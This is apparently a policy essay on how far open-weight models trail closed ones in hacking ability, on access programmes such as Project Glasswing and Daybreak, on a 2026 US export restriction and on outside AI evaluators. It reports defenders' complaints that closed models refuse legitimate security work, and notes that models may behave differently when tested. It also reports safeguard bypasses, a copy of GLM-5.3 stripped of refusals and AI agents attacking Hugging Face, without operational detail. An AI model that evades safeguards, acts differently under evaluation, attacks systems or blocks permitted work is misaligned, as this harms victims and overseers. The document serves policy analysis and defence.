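If a developer withholds a model's weights, other people can't download the same capability until somebody publishes a model that matches it. Several organisations have measured how long that takes. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, compared models on individual benchmarks and found that the best open model had matched the best closed one after 5 to 22 months. A year later, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models. The table's figures from CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with older models are simply the differences between release dates.

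| Tester | What it compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Individual benchmarks | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Combined index | About 3 months on average |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
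| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | About 4 months |

AISI's short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws in a program and breaking codes. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 of them, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The simulated attack involves 32 steps through a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

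AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also have nobody defending them, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they probably look slightly weaker than they are. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

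A gap of four to seven months between closed and open models gives defenders limited time to fix flaws. Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of flaw in hospital software in January. An open model will probably be able to do the same between May and August. If hospitals take three months to check and install an update, the software's maker has to find and fix the flaw within one to four months of the closed model's appearance. If it doesn't start looking until April, some hospitals may still be vulnerable when the open model arrives. If nobody looks for the flaw, withholding the weights only delays the attacks, while people who wanted the model for harmless uses go without it.

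The same gap gives much less protection in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine or a new test can take years. AISI measured only cyber tasks, so open models may be closer or further behind in biology.

A developer of open models that holds back a release delays the spread of its capabilities by less than a developer at the closed frontier would. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of July, did better in CAISI's hacking tests. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.2, a model at least as good at hacking would still have been openly available about six weeks later. Restraint therefore seems pointless to each open developer on its own, although several developers holding back together would cause a much longer delay.

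### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview made a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, so Anthropic limited it to approved organisations. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its measurements whether open models would match that jump. GLM-5.3 was the first serious test of whether they would.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies examined the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In a Reuters report, Baptista and Chen quoted one view that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated at managing the risks of open weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. By Z.ai's own figures, the model was about as good as Anthropic's newer Mythos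 5 at finding flaws. It was worse at turning them into working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on the ExploitBench test.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model significantly increased what attackers could do. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on. *GLM-5.3 di Z.ai*, an Italian news report from TecnoAndroid, gives more of the figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers also altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused only 2% to 12% of harmful requests, down from more than 90%. The computing cost about €3,800, and they thought an experienced team could do it for about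 €1,000.

A difference of six attempts out of 410 could be chance, so on this test GLM-5.3 had more or less caught up with Mythos Preview in under five months. Other tests show a larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the newest closed models. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Irregular still rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open model it had tested, and the model didn't refuse any of the attacks. CAISI also called it the most capable open model for cyber tasks, about four months behind the leading American systems.

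Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open ones, but Irregular and CAISI support its main claim about what GLM-5.3 can do. Its claim about harm needs more evidence. The marginal risk is how much more attackers can achieve with GLM-5.3 than with Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or a hosted model whose safeguards they have bypassed. The difference may be large. CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, well below the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, although the two may not have run the test in the same way. But a higher score on a simulated task doesn't show how many more companies criminals will break into.

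Z.ai replied within hours. Li Zixuan, its head of global operations, wrote that businesses widely used its models for defence, and that GLM-5.3 had already found 4,249 vulnerabilities and helped protect 389 open-source projects. Anthropic claims that the defenders it gave early access to Mythos Preview have found more than 10,000. Neither number is a good measure of safety, because some flaws are trivial and finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it. Z.ai also argues more broadly that small security teams and volunteer programmers need these tools too, and that a few closed developers shouldn't choose who gets them. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers.

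The defenders' best example is Hugging Face's use of the previous model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July break-in after closed models refused to help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of more than 17,000 actions was full of real attack commands, and the closed providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. With GLM-5.2, the staff finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

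Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, shares Hugging Face's complaint. He told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate work on attack code.

The case is strong evidence that open models help defenders in an emergency. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, so a ban on open weights would not have stopped them, but it would have taken away the model that Hugging Face used to investigate. The case is weaker evidence for publishing every new model, because GLM-5.2 was enough for the investigation and GLM-5.3 didn't exist yet. Developers of closed models could also solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Hugging Face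 is the main website for open models, so it has an interest in this advice.

Nobody has measured whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Defenders can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. But attackers need only one flaw, and they benefit most from organisations that install repairs late or never. An open model could therefore make a large software company safer while making a small clinic less safe.

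### Openness, power and freedom

Long before GLM-5.3, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how openness would affect much more powerful AI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he distinguished between openness about code and scientific methods, about safety techniques, and about a developer's goals. He expected openness to be mostly good in the short and medium term, because people can use existing inventions for the cost of copying them and build on them.

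Bostrom was less sure about the long-term effects of openness. If competitors can copy everything the leading developer does, it has almost no head start and can't slow down to work on safety without another developer overtaking it. But openness also makes it less likely that one company or government will use advanced AI to dominate everyone else. He did not think either consideration clearly outweighed the other. He was more confident that developers should share safety techniques, which make every developer's systems safer.

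Bostrom was writing mainly about papers and code, before there were useful general-purpose models to download, but his argument about head starts still applies. If open models are four to seven months behind, a leading developer that stopped for six months might lose its lead. But its closed competitors would probably overtake it before open models did, so keeping weights secret would not by itself let anyone slow down.

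Bostrom weighs the spread of power against other consequences, while some defenders of open models treat it as a matter of political freedom. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing the strongest models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have them. He thinks a society should trust its members with powerful tools and deal with the people who misuse them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

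People who have a model's weights can use it without a company watching them or deciding which questions it will answer. Because the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model were public, the American search company Perplexity was able to retrain it to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and published the result in February 2025. Public weights also let people remove a model's safeguards against writing malicious software, and no licence or technical protection can reliably prevent this while still allowing changes like Perplexity's.

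Supporters of restriction reply that other people have freedoms too. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an attack did not agree to that risk, and can't avoid it by refusing to use AI. Supporters can also accept that a few companies have too much power and still prefer to regulate those companies, or make them share access, instead of giving the same capabilities to everyone at once.

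Much of the argument over GLM-5.3 is about facts that better research could settle. Investigators could record which models criminals use and what they used before. Software makers could publish how quickly they fix the flaws that AI finds and how quickly customers install the fixes. Another laboratory trial, with current models and more people, would narrow the range of estimates for biology. If attackers turned out to gain very little from open weights, some people who now favour restriction would probably change their minds.

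People can agree on the facts about a model and still disagree about whether to publish it, because they weigh those facts differently. For example, they might all agree that publishing a model would save thousands of small companies money and carry a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that killed many people. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes would refuse to publish it. Someone who thinks that control by a few companies is a serious harm in itself might accept the risk even if the savings were small. People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is incomplete. Howard places it on anyone who wants to restrict a tool. Those who favor caution place it on the developer, because a mistaken restriction can be lifted a month later but a published model can't be withdrawn.

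## Sharing out access to models that are not released

A developer that thinks a model's weights are too dangerous to publish can still offer restricted access to the model. It then has to decide who gets access, what they may do with it, and whether anyone it turns down can complain. For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government made some of these decisions.

### Structured access

This arrangement is usually called "structured access", a name that comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane reasoned that because a model is both information and a tool, a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to copy it. Publishing only part of the information works badly. When Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT, they left out the code that produced its text because they worried about offensive replies. The chatbot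 was unusable without such code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who can use a model and for what, through the model's refusals or through checks on customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. This is much easier to prevent if the weights stay on the developer's servers. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI approved its users, banned some uses such as spam, and judged other uses case by case. It could also block people who broke the rules, or change the rules later.

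Shevlane expected people to object that this concentrates power in developers. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, just as governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power as widely as it seems to, because everyone who downloads it can use it freely but has no say over how others use it. His first argument works only if someone outside the company sets the rules. By 2026, developers had built most of the controls he described, but they still wrote most of the rules themselves.

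### How developers control access now

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor the conversation and block requests that look like hacking. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it.

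Like Hugging Face's staff, many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI responded by expanding Daybreak, its access programme for security work. One tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the outer filters from the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol model. The other, Daybreak Red, provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. This table shows how often each version completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

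| Version | Who can use it | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Approved defenders who also do attack research | 95.0% |

The test leaves out the more ordinary work that OpenAI recommends Blue for, such as analysing malicious software. But Blue makes almost no difference on the riskiest tasks, so what a defender can do depends on which tier OpenAI approves them for.

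OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, limits them to approved uses, monitors their activity and requires legal statements from them. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Anthropic normally stores what customers send to Mythos and what they get back for 30 days to look for misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some companies can't accept that, and Anthropic lets certain approved security teams opt out.

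A developer can also share a model's results without giving people direct access to the model. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security, in which Mythos 5 scans their own code and lists flaws and suggested repairs. Customers can't prompt Mythos themselves, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. This approach reaches more people, but they can use Mythos only for jobs that Anthropic has chosen in advance.

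### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave approved organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement didn't name them. Tech Brew, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the Pentagon was among the early members.

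Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, which would be about $2 million each if 50 organisations shared it equally. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the output price of Opus 4.8. The price has since fallen to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2.

The count of more than 10,000 flaws mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and includes only serious and critical flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. These are the partners' own counts, and outsiders can't check most of them until the repairs are public.

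Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software is better documented. Mythos Preview examined more than 1,000 projects and flagged 6,202 suspected flaws as serious or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them.

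Many of those maintainers are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they had time to write fixes. They were already busy before Glasswing began. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on security reports produced with AI (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

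Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source foundations at the launch and let maintainers apply for access through a separate programme. In August it added a $35 million fund, which provides Claude credits rather than cash. Credits can help maintainers write repairs faster, but Anthropic had said the main shortage was of people to check, report and repair the flaws.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking the company to cancel these secrecy terms. He wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, according to Gizmodo. He also complained that Anthropic had picked about forty companies and left out vulnerable organisations of every size, according to the text his office published in *Gottheimer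 Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*.

Anthropic changed the terms in May. Quartz (2026) reports that partners may now share findings with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they follow the usual rules for responsibly disclosing flaws. Anthropic says the partners had originally asked for confidentiality.

Gottheimer's office presents the change as a response to him. American Banker notes that he released the letter on the day the news came out. But The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. He may have sent the letter earlier, or Anthropic may already have been reconsidering the terms.

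On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications providers. To be chosen, they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among them.

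In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Security teams can now apply for the tier that suits their work instead of waiting for an invitation.

### OpenAI's restricted access to Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The public version reviews code and fixes flaws but refuses to write even a demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

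| | Anthropic's Glasswing | OpenAI's full cyber access to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First users | 11 named partners and over 40 others | The US government and companies in its trusted-access programme |
| Names published | Some | None |
| Version for the public | Two months later, as Fable 5 | Rollout began the same week |
| How others get in | By invitation at first, by application since October | By applying to Daybreak, once OpenAI extends it to Astra |

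OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its testers protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name them. Its selection is harder to judge than Anthropic's, because outsiders cannot tell whether the testers include a hospital group or only large security companies. OpenAI also sees selling cyber-defence as an important source of income, so the companies it approves for safety reasons may be ones it also wants as customers.

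### What the US government did in June and July 2026

The US government's temporary restriction on two Anthropic models, mentioned earlier, began three days after their release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | A presidential executive order set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners |
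| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for foreign nationals to use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

The 12 June order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without a detailed explanation. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for Americans too.

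The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic later tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. If the test is right, the bypass added very little risk. Anthropic ran the test while trying to get Fable back on sale, but it also reports that government testers at CAISI found Fable's safeguards extremely strong. To satisfy officials, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

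The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips going to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

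Both grounds have problems. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It also isn't clear that using a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, and the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export.

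The department's best argument is probably that foreign companies could distil the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. With effort, people can also work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

An American legal-technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

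American organisations regained access to Mythos first. According to Tech Policy Press, the letter of 26 June, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on the list. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms had been in the programme before the order.

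On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI had received no export order, so the case against Anthropic seems to have given officials influence over a competitor without having to use the law again. Officials also kept a say over Mythos after lifting the controls. In August, Anthropic was still expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government".

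### Users outside the United States

The withdrawal took away tools that foreign organisations had been using for defence. It weakened the cyber-defences of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When access to Mythos began to return, a Canadian working for an approved American bank could use it before a Canadian bank could. On 30 June, the controls were gone, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government about its international partners.

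Ordinary users abroad could not use Fable for about 19 days. Most could switch to other Claude models, which stayed available, but a company that had built Fable into its products first had to find every place where its software called the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to keep a list of these connections and the foreign employees who use them.

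How the interruption happened matters more to a foreign government than how long it lasted. A private letter from an American official to an American company ended the service, and other countries had no part in the decision and no obvious way to contest it. A German hospital system that relies on a closed American model could lose it the same way. The order therefore gave other countries a reason to use open models, including Chinese ones, contrary to the aim of American policy.

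### For and against choosing the users

Restricted access gives defenders time to repair flaws before criminals have a comparable model. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox this way, and everyone who installed the new version benefited without using Mythos. Willison, an independent programmer, points out that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought giving trusted teams a head start was a reasonable trade-off in this case. In June Anthropic expected competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and by August GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up on one test. The head start had so far helped more with finding flaws than with repairing them. After six weeks, 75 of 530 serious open-source flaws had been repaired.

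A developer can also withdraw access, as Anthropic did on the day it received the order. Withdrawing access would have prevented a lot of harm if the bypass had been as serious as officials feared. But it interrupted a lot of legitimate work, and according to Anthropic's evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

Critics object that a private company shouldn't choose which organisations get protection first. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their smaller competitors had no access to Mythos Preview when it launched. Prioritising organisations by how many people an attack on them would affect also favours large ones. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes a related worry that threat information was staying within a small group of large companies.

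A good argument for starting with large organisations is that their repairs also protect their customers. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a dentist's office that installs the update is safer too, so giving Microsoft access may protect more small businesses than giving it to those businesses directly. But this doesn't help a regional hospital with its own custom software, which no launch partner will repair. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. While only a few hundred have them, whoever grants access has to turn down many deserving applicants, who have good reason to ask how the decision was made.

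### Scoring Glasswing for fairness

Six tests help show whether a programme shares out access fairly. In this table, Glasswing scores 1 on a test if Anthropic made a clear public commitment that meets it, 0.5 if Anthropic met it partly or only in practice, and 0 if nothing in its announcements meets it.

| Test | April 2026 | June 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | 0.5 | 0.5 | Anthropic described the kind of organisation it wanted, but not its full requirements |
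| A named decision-maker | 0 | 0 | Anthropic chose, but named no person or committee |
| Appeal | 0 | 0 | It described no way to challenge a refusal |
| An expiry date | 0 | 0 | It hoped to widen access but set no date for ending or renewing the limits |
| Freedom to publish findings | 0 | 1 | It dropped the secrecy terms in May |
| Places for public bodies | 0.5 | 0.5 | Some reportedly took part, but it reserved no places |
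| Total out of 6 | 1 | 2 | |

The applications that Anthropic opened in October let more people ask for access, but they don't provide a way to appeal a refusal. The scores also don't measure whether Anthropic chose well. They rate only the procedure, so a company could score zero after choosing the right organisations in secret, or get full marks after choosing badly.

Anthropic could raise its June score to 5.5 without admitting any more organisations if it published its full criteria, named a committee, let that committee hear appeals and set an expiry date for the limits on access. Publishing detailed security requirements might help an impostor prepare an application, and appeals would take up staff time during an emergency. A fixed end date would be reckless if the safeguards weren't ready, but Anthropic could set a date on which the limits lapse unless it publishes reasons for renewing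 them.

When the government cut off Fable, Anthropic argued that officials should block a model only through a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Organisations that Anthropic turns away could reasonably ask for the same from it. Lutnick at least signed his order, and a customer could challenge it in court.

In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually take over large security projects like this one. Shevlane proposed something similar in 2022, a shared platform whose own experts would decide who can use which capabilities. Such a body could turn down a developer's best customers without losing any income. But it would need to know what each model can do, which would depend on how much access the developer gave it.

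## Giving outside experts a real say

Independent bodies that share out access to a closed model, researchers who test a model for flaws, and investigators who try to explain an accident all need information that only the developer has. The developer can limit what they find by choosing what to show them, and what the public learns by choosing what they may publish. Until recently, developers often brought in outside testers only shortly before a release. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let some outside testers work inside their companies.

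### What outside experts can do

| Role | What the expert does | What the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Looks for failures and dangerous abilities | The right version of the model, enough runs, and permission to try to break it |
| Investigate | Works out how and why an incident happened | Logs, training records and staff who can speak freely |
| Advise | Recommends a course of action | Early notice, and an answer when the developer disagrees |
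| Certify | States whether the developer met a standard | A published standard, records to check and no stake in the result |
| Veto | Stops a release or a training run | A law, or a power written into the company's own rules |

Most outside experts who work with AI developers test or advise. AGMAI, the academics' advisory group on mathematics, could ask OpenAI to publish the cost of each result but couldn't require it to. Certification is at an early stage because evaluators and developers haven't agreed on what to certify. OpenAI told NPR, the US public broadcaster, that no standards yet exist for assessments by outsiders working inside a company (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, republished by Boise State Public Radio).

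No private evaluator has a veto. An evaluator can publish a warning about a model, and the developer can release it anyway. Governments can stop a release, as Anthropic found in June, and in some companies so can the directors or the trustees who appoint them. A veto would give an evaluator's findings much more weight. It would also let a few unelected specialists keep a useful model from everyone, and it would give developers a strong reason to choose lenient evaluators.

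### How much of the model they can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors can't do their job properly with only black-box access, meaning they can ask a model questions and read its answers but nothing more. One bad answer is enough to prove that a model fails, but this kind of testing is a poor way to show that a model is safe, because testers have to guess which prompts might cause trouble and may miss them.

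An auditor with partial access to a model's internals, sometimes called grey-box access, might see the probability of each possible next word. A model that refuses a dangerous request 100 times in a row may have been close to answering on every attempt, and the probabilities would show this.

Full access to the weights, or white-box access, allows a more systematic search. The auditor can calculate how a small change to any part of the prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, make the most promising change, and repeat. The auditor can also retrain the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to find out whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught it to refuse. If the weights are published, any researcher can do the same without asking permission.

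Casper and his co-authors add access to information outside the model, such as documents, code, training data and internal test results, and to the staff who produced them. This access is useful even without access to the weights. A document may show that the developer knew about a failure, and an engineer may know which test was badly designed.

The usual objection is that each outsider with access to the weights is another person who could leak them. Casper and his co-authors reply that auditors can run white-box tests through a specially built API, or on the company's own machines, without taking a copy of the weights. A more basic limitation is that researchers still can't reliably work out a model's behaviour from its weights, so an auditor with "full access" may learn less than that term implies.

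The 2024 argument is now close to official policy at the leading companies, but their practice lags behind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the goal of closing the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about the developers' systems. Evaluators have meanwhile started asking for more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the paper among earlier arguments and says that even thorough testing of a finished model would miss important risks. Developers use models internally long before releasing them, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

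### How many runs are enough

An evaluator with the right kind of access can still get too little of it. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous in 1% of its runs. The chance that one run looks fine is 0.99, and the chance that n separate runs all look fine is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the evaluator needs

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 299 runs. For rare failures, dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer.

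| How often the failure occurs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1% |

If a developer caps an evaluator at 100 runs, the evaluator therefore has a 37% chance of missing a failure that would happen hundreds of times a day in a product with tens of thousands of daily runs. Long agent tasks are also expensive. AISI paid $85 for one run of its simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.5. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $25,000 and 2,995 about $255,000. An evaluator without free credits or a large budget can't look for rare failures.

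The formula assumes that the runs don't affect one another and that the tests resemble real use. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents did affect one another, so testing 300 of them separately would have shown very little of what 1,200 did once they could exchange messages.

### Permission to test

A researcher who pays for an ordinary account can test a closed model without asking, but may break its terms of service. Developers commonly ban users from bypassing safeguards or producing harmful material, and safety testing often requires both. The developer can close the account. In the United States, the researcher may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers, and the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the first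 law, but that policy doesn't clearly cover someone testing a chatbot for racial bias, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for researchers who test AI systems in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue them. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts for this testing, or at least to give them a fair appeal. The technical protection matters because a researcher who loses an account halfway through a study can't finish it, even if nobody sues.

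Developers worry that malicious users will pretend to be researchers. Longpre and his co-authors suggest that universities or another independent body could vet applicants, so that the developer doesn't have to trust everyone but can't pick only friendly critics. A safe harbour also leaves criminal law in place, so it wouldn't protect someone who used a model to attack a real company.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a second proposal from many of the same researchers in 2025, covers what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It calls for a standard report that names the model and version, explains how to reproduce the problem and identifies who might be affected. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports, and a shared centre would pass them on to other companies. The idea of a shared centre comes from software security. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards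 often works on its competitors' models too, so telling only one developer leaves the others' users exposed.

Developers have adopted parts of these ideas. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI widened its legal safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 to people who found a general way around certain biological safeguards. The companies chose who could take part, and the bounties covered a narrow set of flaws, so they did not help researchers who had found a different kind of problem.

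The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the broadest commitment. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their strongest models for research after release. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow basic rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, and Meta refused. Developers still select the evaluators, but must publish their selection criteria.

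### The attack on Hugging Face

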